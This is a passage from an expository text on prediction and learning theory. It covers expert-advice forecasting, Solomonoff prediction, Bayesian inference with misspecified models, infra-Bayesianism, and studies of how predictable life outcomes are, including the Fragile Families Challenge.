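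The learning rate has to suit the length of the run. A forecaster who keeps the 2.3 percent penalty for all 10 million days has a bound of about 129,700 mistakes, or 1.3 percent, and a longer run does not bring that percentage closer to 1. If the length is unknown, the forecaster can use a *doubling trick*, which tunes the algorithm for a guessed length and restarts it with a larger guess once the run exceeds the first. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) applies this trick to guesses about the number of mistakes the best adviser will make, which increases the bound on the regret by only a small constant factor.

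They also show that no algorithm can improve on the constant factor in $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ when there are many advisers and many days. The hard case is one where the weather and all the advisers' forecasts are coin flips. Every forecaster is then wrong on about half the days, but the luckiest of the $N$ advisers will have made about $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ fewer mistakes than average. Nobody can know in advance who that will be. Regret, by definition, includes this gap, even though the lucky adviser has no skill that the forecaster failed to use.

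An adviser who is wrong on only 1 percent of days is far from this worst case. If the forecaster knows a limit $M^*$ on the best adviser's mistakes and tunes $\eta$ to it, a second bound applies:

$$E \le M^* + \sqrt{2 M^* \ln N} + \ln N$$

This gives about 1,125 mistakes in 100,000 days and 101,200 in 10 million. With a perfect adviser, $M^* = 0$ and only $\ln N$ remains, about seven mistakes. The formula covers the cases with and without a perfect adviser, much as the bound for small error floors did for the learner with one cut.

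### From advisers to infinite classes of rules

The bound contains the logarithm of the number of advisers, so it is useless for an infinite class of rules. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz instead build a finite set of artificial advisers that covers every rule in the class.

Their construction uses the standard optimal algorithm. If some rule in the class generated the labels, this algorithm would make at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. Reversing its answers on exactly the days of those mistakes would reproduce the rule's labels. So the construction creates one adviser for every possible set of up to $d$ days, and each adviser runs the algorithm but reverses its answers on the days in its set. For every rule in the class, one of these advisers makes the same predictions over the whole run. There are roughly $T^d$ advisers, and applying weighted majority to them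 gives a regret of at most about $\sqrt{d\,T \ln T / 2}$.

The same paper proves that no learner can guarantee a regret below $\sqrt{d\,T/8}$. For a class of dimension 1 and 100,000 days, the lower and upper limits on the guaranteed regret are about 112 and 760 mistakes. The Littlestone dimension therefore determines whether a learner can approach the best rule's error rate when the data are arbitrary, just as it determines whether a finite mistake bound exists when some rule is perfect. It is a poor guide to how much computation a learner needs, and simulating $T^d$ advisers is practical only for tiny problems.

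These regret bounds allow for any pattern of mistakes by the best rule, including a pattern designed to confuse the learner. The authors also study a milder case, in which one rule is correct but each recorded label is wrong with probability at most $\gamma$, independently of the others. If the learner knows $\gamma$ and there are $N$ rules, its expected number of disagreements with the correct rule is at most

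$$\frac{\ln N}{1 - 2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

For 1,024 rules, that is fewer than nine disagreements with 1 percent noise and about 52 with 25 percent noise, however long the run. The learner can become far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

The learner's predictions will still differ from the recorded labels on about 1 percent of days forever. These mismatches are harmless if the records are wrong, for example because a rain gauge was broken, but not if the weather could not be predicted from the available readings.

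### Three meanings of "occasional mistakes"

The phrase "occasional mistakes" can mean a finite number of mistakes, an error rate that approaches zero, or an error rate that stays constant. The first two are easy to confuse, but the number of mistakes can grow without limit even as the error rate approaches zero.

Suppose some cut on a continuous scale separates the labels perfectly, the inputs come independently from one distribution, and the learner places its cut at the lowest input labelled 1 so far. It is wrong only when a new input labelled 1 is lower than all the earlier ones. On day $t$, each of the $t$ inputs is equally likely to be the lowest one labelled 1, so the chance that it is the newest is at most $1/t$. These chances add up to at most about 12 expected mistakes in 100,000 days and 17 in 10 million. The error rate approaches zero, but the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no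 upper limit.

The table compares this learner with the forecasters above. The first row is a strict limit, and the others are limits on the expected number.

| What is assumed | 100,000 days | 10 million days | Kind of "occasional" |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of 1,024 advisers is never wrong | 10 | 10 | finite total |
| some cut on a continuous scale is never wrong; inputs are independent | 12 | 17 | vanishing rate |
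| one of 1,024 rules is correct; independent noise flips 1% of labels | 1,009 | 100,009 | constant rate |
| the best of 1,024 advisers is wrong on 1% of days, in any pattern | 1,589 | 105,900 | constant rate |

The total number of mistakes stays finite only if the class contains a perfect rule and, when inputs can come in any order, has a finite Littlestone dimension. For the cuts, a perfect rule and independent inputs are enough to bring the error rate to zero, but not to keep the total finite. If the best rule has a constant error rate, learning can remove only the excess over that rate. "Vanishing regret" means that the average excess per day goes to zero. A forecaster with vanishing regret can still be wrong 1 percent or 40 percent of the time, depending on the best adviser.

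A forecaster that makes finitely many mistakes can still do worse for a long time than one that never stops making them. With $2^{1000}$ advisers, one of them perfect, the halving algorithm could make 1,000 mistakes, all in the first 1,000 days. An adviser with a constant error rate of 1 percent would need about 100,000 days to make that many, so in this case the halving algorithm makes fewer mistakes overall only if forecasting continues for longer than that.

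### A class that contains every computable target

To get a finite total, the forecaster needs a perfect adviser on the list, so it is tempting to put every conceivable adviser on it. An infinite list can't have equal weights that add up to 1, but unequal weights work. Give adviser number $i$ the weight $1/(i(i+1))$ and follow the side with more weight among those who have never been wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, and the perfect adviser's weight $w$ always stays, so the forecaster makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. If the perfect adviser is number 1,000 on the list, the limit is 19. If it is number one million, the limit is 39. (Littlestone and Warmuth extend this to infinite lists without a perfect adviser, where the cost of finding number $i$ is still proportional to $\log i$.)

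In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using as advisers all the programs that a universal computer can run, each producing a sequence of zeros and ones. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. The predictor keeps the programs whose output matches everything seen so far and predicts the next bit from their weights. The length in bits of the shortest program for the true sequence is the sequence's *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$. That program has weight $2^{-K}$, and a predictor that always picks the likelier bit makes at most $K$ mistakes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also connects this method to halving and contrasts it with a predictor that uses only the simplest surviving explanation. A mistake by that predictor may eliminate just one candidate, so its error bound can be exponentially worse.

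The sequence may also be partly random. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares Solomonoff's predictor with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities and always picks the likelier outcome. If the ideal predictor expects $E_I$ mistakes, Solomonoff's expects fewer than

$$E_I + H + \sqrt{4 E_I H + H^2}$$

where $H$ is at most $K \ln 2$ plus a constant, and $K$ is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. When $E_I$ is finite, so is the total. Otherwise the excess grows only like $\sqrt{E_I}$. Suppose the weather follows a 1,000-bit program with 1 percent noise. Ignoring the constant, the bound is about 3,500 mistakes in 100,000 days, or 3.5 percent, and 117,400 in 10 million days, or 1.2 percent.

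Hutter illustrates the bound with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black and two white faces and the other with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. A bet on the colour costs \$3 and pays \$5 if correct, so a player who is wrong less than 40 percent of the time makes money. A player who knew the dealer's rule would be wrong a third of the time. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't know the rule, but the bound guarantees an expected profit after roughly 230 rounds for each bit of $K$, or about 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule. Most of that wait is due to the randomness of the dice. To make money, the player must also bet on the likelier colour every time. Someone who knows the probabilities but bets on each colour in proportion to them is wrong four times in nine and loses money.

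*Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives the same inequality for any weighted class that contains the truth, with $H$ at most $\ln(1/w)$. For 1,024 equally weighted candidates, $H$ is at most 6.9, compared with about 693 for the 1,000-bit program. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that, in general, no better error bound is possible. Widening the class makes it more likely to contain the truth but leads to more mistakes along the way. $K$ is finite for every target but has no upper limit across all targets. The universally consistent learners of the previous section have the same weakness.

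### What the wide class costs

The main drawback of Solomonoff's predictor is that no computer can run it, because its weights are not computable. No computable predictor can completely replace it either, as Legg (2006) shows with a simple argument in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate its prediction for the next bit and output the opposite. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the predictor is wrong at every step. Randomising the predictions doesn't avoid the problem, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output the less likely bit, which leaves the predictor no better than a coin flip.

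The program that writes this sequence is barely longer than the predictor. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of about $n$, so no short algorithm can learn every moderately complex sequence, even with unlimited time and data. One predictor that does learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ runs all programs of up to $n$ bits and follows those that match the data. However, it needs as input the number of those programs that will keep producing output forever, which no general procedure can compute.

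A second problem is that program length depends on the computer, or in practice on the programming language. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in an ordinary language "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that on other universal machines the second program is shorter, so the predictor built on them predicts a one. The usual reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines adds at most that length to $K$, and the predictions converge as data accumulate. Neth accepts this reply for the ideal predictor, which cannot be computed, but shows that computable approximations do not always converge to each other.

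The fixed length of the translation program is also less reassuring for a forecaster with a finite horizon. A translation of 10,000 bits could add up to 10,000 mistakes to the bound, and the theory doesn't limit when they occur. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) explains that bounds on total error suit a predictor judged over a whole run, but give no guarantee about the next observation after a fixed number of past ones. Legg's definition of successful learning has the same gap, because it requires the predictor to eventually stop making mistakes, but its user may never know whether it has.

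## A Bayesian learner whose models are all wrong

The error bounds for Solomonoff's predictor hold only if one of its programs describes the sequence correctly. Practical learners have far fewer candidates, and often none of them is correct. The *Bayesian* learner in this section starts with a probability for each candidate model, the *prior*. After every observation, it multiplies each model's current probability by the probability that model had given to the outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Its forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by these updated probabilities, the *posterior*.

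Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the learner considers only two models, one with a 30 percent chance of heads and one with an 80 percent chance. The learner gives each model a prior of one half.

### Growing certainty about a wrong model

Each head multiplies the odds on the 80 percent model by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each tail divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. To find out which effect wins in the long run, we need the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) of each model from the truth. For a true distribution $P$ and a model $Q$, it is

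$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the average, over the outcomes that really occur, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the two models,

$$D(0.6\|0.3) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.192, \qquad D(0.6\|0.8) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105$$

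*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy, 2021) shows that a model's divergence equals its expected cross-entropy loss minus a term that is the same for every model. Here that term is 0.673 nats per flip, the loss of someone who knows the coin's bias exactly. It is the Bayes error for this loss. The approximation error is 0.105, and the error floor is their sum, 0.778.

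Each flip is expected to raise the logarithm of the odds by about 0.087, the difference between the two divergences. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds in favor of the 80 percent model are $e^{8.74}$, or about 6,200 to 1. After 200 flips with 120 heads, they are about 39 million to 1.

The learner's forecast gets worse as it sees more flips. Before the first flip, it averages its two models and forecasts a 55 percent chance of heads, which is five points off. The forecast then moves to 80 percent and stays there, 20 points off. A posterior of 60 percent on the 80 percent model would give exactly the right forecast, but the posterior keeps moving toward 100 percent because Bayes' rule is applied as if one of the two models were true.

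How much this matters depends on how the forecast is used. If the learner only has to call heads or tails, it calls heads every time and is wrong on 40 percent of flips, which is the best anyone could do. But suppose that before each flip it pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if the coin lands heads. It expects to gain 10 cents per ticket but loses 10 cents on average, or about \$1,000 over 10,000 flips.

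The figure of 6,200 to 1 is for a typical run, and single runs vary a lot. The learner favours the worse model if 56 or fewer of the 100 flips are heads, which happens about 24 percent of the time. With 50 heads, the odds are 800,000 to 1 in favour of the worse model. If the coin had an 80 percent chance of heads, the learner would favour the worse model after 100 flips in only about one in 20 million runs.

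Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use a similar example in which the coin is fair and the two models put the chance of heads at 20 and 80 percent, so both are equally wrong. The odds between the models should ideally stay near even, but after 100 flips there is a 37 percent chance that they favour one model by at least a million to one. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) studies the same problem in linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships. It documents overconfidence in two prominent applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience, and finds that a moderate change in the sample can shift nearly all the probability to another model. The risk of overconfidence is highest when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has many adjustable parameters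 that the others lack, and when they underestimate how variable the data are.

### Berk's theorem

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that the coin example follows a general rule. As observations accumulate, the posterior probability concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, whether or not any of them is correct. Roughly, the theorem requires that:

- the observations come independently from one unchanging distribution;
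- the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the best models;
- the models' probabilities vary continuously with their parameters, and their average log loss is well behaved;
- the range of parameters is closed and bounded, or the models far out in it fit badly enough to ignore.

If several models tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior may not settle on one of them. With the fair coin, the log odds between the 20 and 80 percent models form a random walk, so the learner keeps swinging from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other.

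*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the closest parameter, but the curve can have the wrong width. Suppose a scale's errors have a standard deviation of 2 grams and the model assumes 1 gram. The posterior still converges on the true weight, but the learner's 95 percent intervals are half as wide as they should be. They contain the true weight only 67 percent of the time, whether the learner has ten weighings or ten million.

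Jewson contrasts a wrong model with a wrong prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, work out both cases for linear regression. The output is a weighted sum of $d$ independent inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The unknown weights have variance $1/d$ each. If the learner's prior is centred on the wrong weights, the extra term in the bound on its average error is proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ observations, and so it vanishes. Now suppose instead that the learner is certain that the last input has no effect. Its average KL divergence from the truth is then at most

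$$\frac{(d-1)(s + \ln T)}{2T} + \frac{s}{2}$$

Here $s = 1/(d\sigma^2)$ is the variance that the ignored input adds to the output, divided by the noise variance. With ten inputs and a noise variance of 0.1, $s$ is 1, and the first term is about 0.25 nats after 100 observations and 0.005 after 10,000. The second term stays at 0.5 nats however many observations there are. It is a floor because the inputs are independent, so the other nine weights cannot make up for the ignored input.

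A second false assumption can lower this floor. If the learner also assumes that the noise variance is $\sigma^2 + 1/d$ instead of $\sigma^2$, the constant term becomes $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + s)$, or 0.35 nats. With a noise variance of 0.001, it falls from 50 nats to 2.3. The learner's best guesses are no more accurate, but it now allows for the effect of the input it ignores, so it no longer treats outputs far from its guess as nearly impossible.

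### The best log score and the fewest mistakes

Berk's theorem is about log loss, and the best model by that measure can be worse at the task than another model. Suppose the learner faces the same 60 percent coin but must choose between a 45 percent model and a 95 percent model. The divergences are 0.045 and 0.556, so the learner soon becomes certain of the 45 percent model. It then calls tails every time and is wrong on 60 percent of flips. With the 95 percent model, it would call heads every time and be wrong on only 40 percent.

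The log score rejects the 95 percent model because it penalizes the model so heavily for each tail. The penalty grows without limit as the probability given to an outcome approaches zero, which is also why, as Jewson notes, a single outlier can change the result considerably.

One remedy is to replace the log loss in Bayes' rule with the loss that matters for the task. The learner then multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a positive number, as the weighted-majority forecaster did with its advisers. Jewson reports that Jiang and Tanner proved in 2008 that using the share of wrong answers as the loss improves classification when the model is wrong. A learner with several tasks may still have no single prediction that is best for all of them. Grünwald and van Ommen point out in the supplement to their paper that the mean minimizes expected squared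 error, while the median minimizes expected absolute error.

### A posterior that does not settle on the best model

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments show that a Bayesian learner can take far longer to find the closest model than Berk's result might suggest, even when that model is also the best one for the task.

In the simplest version, a fair coin determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the output is noise around zero. On tails, the input and output are both exactly zero. The learner averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which wrongly assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The flat line at zero is still the best model by every relevant measure. It has the smallest KL divergence and squared error, and with the right variance it correctly predicts the size of its own errors. It is also the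 simplest model and has a substantial prior.

The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the line the learner should find, yet after 100 data points the posterior favours complicated curves that swing away from zero. The same method worked very well when the data were changed so that the noise really was equal everywhere.

The main experiment has 50 candidate inputs, of which only four affect the output. Half the data points are again exactly zero, and the noise in the rest is twice as large to compensate. On average over 30 runs, the learner chose models with too many inputs and underestimated its own errors. Up to about 100 observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best model. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but do not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many candidates.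 Grünwald and John Langford had already proved such a result for a more artificial classification problem. In that problem, the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad models forever, although the bad models keep changing.

The paper calls its setup "evilly chosen", but a smaller effect remained when the easy points also had some noise. Standard alternatives such as cross-validation also had serious trouble with these data.

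The reason is similar to the one in the coin example, where an even mixture of two bad models gave a better forecast than either. Many curves can pass close to zero at input 0 and spread out elsewhere. Their average forecast is narrow at input 0 and wide elsewhere, which matches the real noise better than any single model can. The mixture therefore gets a better log score than the best model, even though the curves in it are individually poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a better log score corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

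A theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that the Bayesian mixture's total log loss will be at most slightly above that of the best model, even when all the models are wrong. But this doesn't rule out a high squared error, because a low log loss implies a low squared error for a single linear model but not for a mixture. In one run, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found that after about 90 observations the mixture was so far ahead of the best model in log loss that, on the learner's own assumptions, the probability of such a lead was below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion.

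Not every wrong set of models has this problem. The paper calls misspecification "benign" if no mixture of the models is closer to the truth than the best single model, and "bad" if some mixture is. For the coin, allowing every chance of heads from 30 to 80 percent would remove the problem, because every mixture would then be one of the models. For regression, the same fix would require models with arbitrary mixtures of noise distributions, which is impractical.

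### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a *tempered posterior*, which gives the data less influence:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times (\text{probability of the data})^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary Bayes, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner never updates. For the original coin, $\eta = 0.5$ reduces the odds after 60 heads in 100 flips from 6,200:1 to 79:1. The final forecast is still 80 percent, because tempering does not change which model is closest. Tempering can help much more in the regression problem, where the closest model is good but hard to reach. Below a critical value of $\eta$, the tempered posterior is the same as an ordinary posterior over a different set of models that does contain the truth, so the usual convergence theorems apply.

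The right $\eta$ depends on the unknown truth. The obvious approach, choosing the value whose averaged forecasts have the best log score, fails because hypercompression improves exactly that score. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm scores the models separately instead:

1. Choose a list of candidate values, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each new point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
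3. Record the log loss of each model on the new point, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
4. Pick the value of $\eta$ with the lowest total.

Bad models that forecast well only in combination now get a bad score. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4 and performed well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as in the version with correct models, as expected when half the data points contain almost no information. With correct models, it performed only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

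The theory is less complete than the experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that the proof covers only models whose probabilities never differ by more than a fixed factor, and that the chosen $\eta$ depends on the order of the data even when the order has no meaning. Jewson describes other ways to set $\eta$, for example so that 95 percent intervals contain the closest parameter 95 percent of the time, though a single $\eta$ usually cannot do this for every parameter at once.

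### When the learner's choices produce its data

So far, the learner's beliefs have not affected how the coin lands. But when a shop uses its beliefs about demand to set prices, those beliefs affect what it observes, because it only sees how customers respond to the prices it charges. In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko showed that a seller with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its mind forever.

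In an invented example, a seller gets one customer each day and charges either \$1 or \$2, whichever has the higher expected revenue under its current beliefs. The seller considers two models of demand.

| | Chance of a sale at \$1 | Chance of a sale at \$2 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | \$1 |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | \$2 |
| Truth, first case | 60% | 20% | \$1 |
| Truth, second case | 80% | 50% | \$2 |

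In the first case, a seller who thinks model A is likelier charges \$1 and makes a sale on 60 percent of days, as model B predicts. Once B becomes the likelier model, the seller switches to \$2. Sales then drop to 20 percent of days, as model A predicts, and the seller eventually switches back. Berk's theorem does not apply, because the closest model depends on the price. The log odds move towards B by an average of 0.105 per day at \$1 and towards A by 0.193 per day at \$2. These movements balance if the seller charges \$1 on about 65 percent of days in the long run. The seller then earns an average of 53 cents a day, although a fixed price of \$1 would bring in 60 cents.

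In the second case, the seller can get stuck charging the worse price. If it starts out favouring model A, it charges \$1, sales match A's forecast exactly, and its confidence in A tends to grow. It may then earn 80 cents a day forever, when charging \$2 would earn it a dollar a day. Comparing forecasts with sales would not reveal the mistake, because model A is wrong only about sales at \$2, a price the seller never charges.

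In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a general description of where such learning can end. It consists of a strategy and a belief. The strategy must be the best one given the belief, and the belief may include only models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the situations that the strategy produces. They proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

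In the first case, neither fixed price is an equilibrium, because charging either price makes the model that recommends the other one the closer fit. In the only equilibrium, the seller believes equally in both models and charges \$1 on 65 percent of days. The seller's long-run average matches this, even though the price never settles. In the second case, each price has an equilibrium, and one of the two is costly.

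### Infra-Bayesianism

Tempering helps a learner reach its best model but gives no guarantees about a world that none of the learner's models describes. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 to try to provide such guarantees.

A policy can perform well on every model in a class and still behave badly outside it. Suppose that action X gives a loss of 0 and action Y a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes, and that all the agent's models treat its observations as independent coin flips. Consider the policy "choose Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and choose X forever after the first exception". If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern soon breaks and the policy's expected total loss is only 2, so its average regret vanishes over a long horizon. If the observations keep alternating, the policy loses 1 at every step forever.

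An infra-Bayesian agent replaces models with *laws*. A law is a set of probability distributions that describes some regularities and leaves everything else open. The agent evaluates each policy by its expected loss in the worst case that the law allows. For the coin, one law might be that the chance of heads is always between 50 and 70 percent. An agent certain of this law would pay up to 50 cents for the ticket that pays \$1 on heads. It would not lose money on average, even if the chance of heads changed from flip to flip within that range. But it would refuse a ticket at 55 cents, which is a good purchase if the true chance is 60 percent.

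A law can be true without being complete, so a manageable class of laws is more likely to cover the real world than a class of complete models. (Some ordinary Bayesian learners can also learn partial patterns. Solomonoff's predictor, for instance, learns that every second digit is 0 even if no program can generate the others.) The agent learns by keeping its regret low for every law in the class, where regret is its worst-case loss minus that of the best policy for the law. Kosoy proved that the agent can do this for a broad class of laws with finitely many states, as long as it can always get from any state to any other.

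The main objection is that a worst-case guarantee allows strange behaviour when things go better than the worst case. Suppose that touching a hot stove causes a loss of 1, that the agent's only law allows other events to cause a loss of anything from 0 to 10 each day, and that the agent's policy is to touch the stove after any day on which nothing else went wrong. In the worst case, other events cause a loss of 10 every day, so the agent never touches the stove and has no regret. An adversary could make it touch the stove only by forgoing a loss of 10 to cause a loss of 1. If nothing else ever goes wrong, the agent burns its hand every day, and the guarantee still holds.

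One reply is that a natural learning algorithm would not choose this policy, because it would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. That may be true of the algorithm, but it doesn't follow from the guarantee. Another proposal is to add laws that limit the average loss from other events, so that a run of good days no longer looks like a departure from the worst case. But it is hard to choose the period for the average. Ever longer runs of good and bad days would eventually violate any law about a fixed number of days, and an agent would need much of its lifetime to test a law about the whole of it.

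## Predicting life outcomes and labelling images: how irreducible error is measured

We invented the probabilities in the earlier examples of papayas, intervals and coins, so we could calculate their error floors exactly. With real data, we don't know the probabilities. The error of the best model so far is only an upper limit on the floor, because someone may still build a better one. A flat learning curve is also weak evidence that error has reached the floor, as the example with a thousand stripes showed. For language models, researchers estimate the floor by extrapolating from a fitted curve. Another method is to have many people attempt the same prediction.

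### The Fragile Families Challenge

Around 2000, social scientists began to follow thousands of children born in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. They interviewed parents, teachers and later the children themselves, and tested and measured the children at home. In 2017, before outsiders could see the data from age 15, the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge used those data for a prediction contest.

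Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report the results. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades and grit (self-reported perseverance), the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted or the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken job training. The task was to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid entries. The score was

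$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average in the training data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, which ran from 1 to 4, predicting the average gave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.65 points. The best model reduced that to 0.59.

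Complex methods predicted only slightly better than simple ones. The organisers' benchmark was an ordinary regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome (or a similar one) at age 9. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

A low $R^2$ needs careful interpretation when the outcome is yes or no. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that only 6 percent of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21 percent of caregivers had been laid off, which makes the scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose half of all families have a 2 percent risk of eviction and the other half have a 10 percent risk. A forecaster who knew every family's risk exactly would have an $R^2$ of just 0.03, but could still direct help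 to the families with five times the risk.

The submissions also made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, and combining the submissions barely improved accuracy.

One weak team or technique therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores. But the agreement doesn't show that the remaining error is irreducible given those 12,942 variables. All the teams learned from the same families, and only 1,165 of the training families had usable grades. If that is too few to learn how the variables relate to grades, every team would predict less accurately than the variables allow, and probably make similar errors.

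### Interviews with the families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why predictions of grades had failed. They split expected squared error into the standard textbook parts, irreducible and reducible. The irreducible part is the variation in grades among children with identical values on every variable. They call the reducible part *learning error*, which combines approximation, estimation and optimisation error.

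The team compared each child's grades with the prediction of the contest's most accurate model for grades. (That model's builders, Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, describe it as at most 20 percent better than predicting the average.) They deliberately chose many children who had done far better or far worse than predicted. The main interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the actual grades, so as not to steer the conversation towards an explanation. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error:

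- *Events after age 9.* One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His average that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs.
- *Circumstances that the survey did not cover.* While one girl's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning. Her average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04.
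- *Coarse answers.* One girl said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

These stories are plausible explanations, but we can't use them to work out how much of the total error comes from each source. Another child might lose a parent and keep the same grades. The interviews also didn't produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

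Learning error is probably large as well. Even if every variable had only two values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from about two thousand families.

The effect of "more data" therefore depends on whether it means more families or more variables. More families would reduce only learning error. More variables would reduce irreducible error but could raise learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

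Lundberg and colleagues expect that life outcomes will usually be hard to predict from surveys. They allow for exceptions, such as predicting only one day ahead or predicting an outcome that closely follows its own earlier value. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* fits this expectation. Its best algorithm used basic social and demographic facts to predict age at death and reached an $R^2$ of 0.013, with most predictions falling between 76 and 82.

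### Can anyone know the limit?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. They argue that any statement about predictability depends on the information available at the time. Apparent noise may come from a badly measured outcome, missing or badly measured inputs, or a model of the wrong form, all of which research can improve. Only the randomness left after perfect measurement and modelling would be irreducible. Nobody can observe how much of it there is, so nobody can tell how close current predictions are to the limit. Yan and Rahal also worry that policy may suffer, because people who believe a bad outcome is unpredictable may stop looking for ways to foresee and prevent it.

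New kinds of data sometimes help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, those from genetic data or expert assessment. This is evidence that a child's writing is informative, but it is weaker evidence about the Challenge, which covered different outcomes and a different generation in another country.

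The definitions that Lundberg and colleagues had published the year before already contain much of a reply. They define irreducible error for a particular *task*, which consists of a set of variables, an outcome and a way of drawing the training sample. Adding essays creates a new task with its own irreducible error and leaves that of the old task unchanged. The old task's irreducible error is the relevant one for a social worker who has to decide today with the survey answers on file.

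The time gap strengthens this reply. Even the best survey at age 9 cannot record a death at age 12; it can at most record things that make the death more likely. Some error must remain unless everything that will matter is already settled and measurable at age 9.

Yan and Rahal accept much of this. They say that some outcomes may be random and some data impossible to collect, and that a vote three elections away is harder to predict than the next one. Like Lundberg and colleagues, they agree that a floor exists for a fixed task and that new measurements can lower it. The two sides disagree about how high the floor is, and Yan and Rahal have the stronger argument. An $R^2$ of 0.2 for grades implies that irreducible error makes up at most about 80 percent of the variance, given the survey's variables. The true share could be much lower, because there were so few families to learn from.

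Predicting a different outcome can also lower the irreducible error. If the Challenge had used grades averaged over several years, the boy's term in the basement would have mattered much less.

### Completeness

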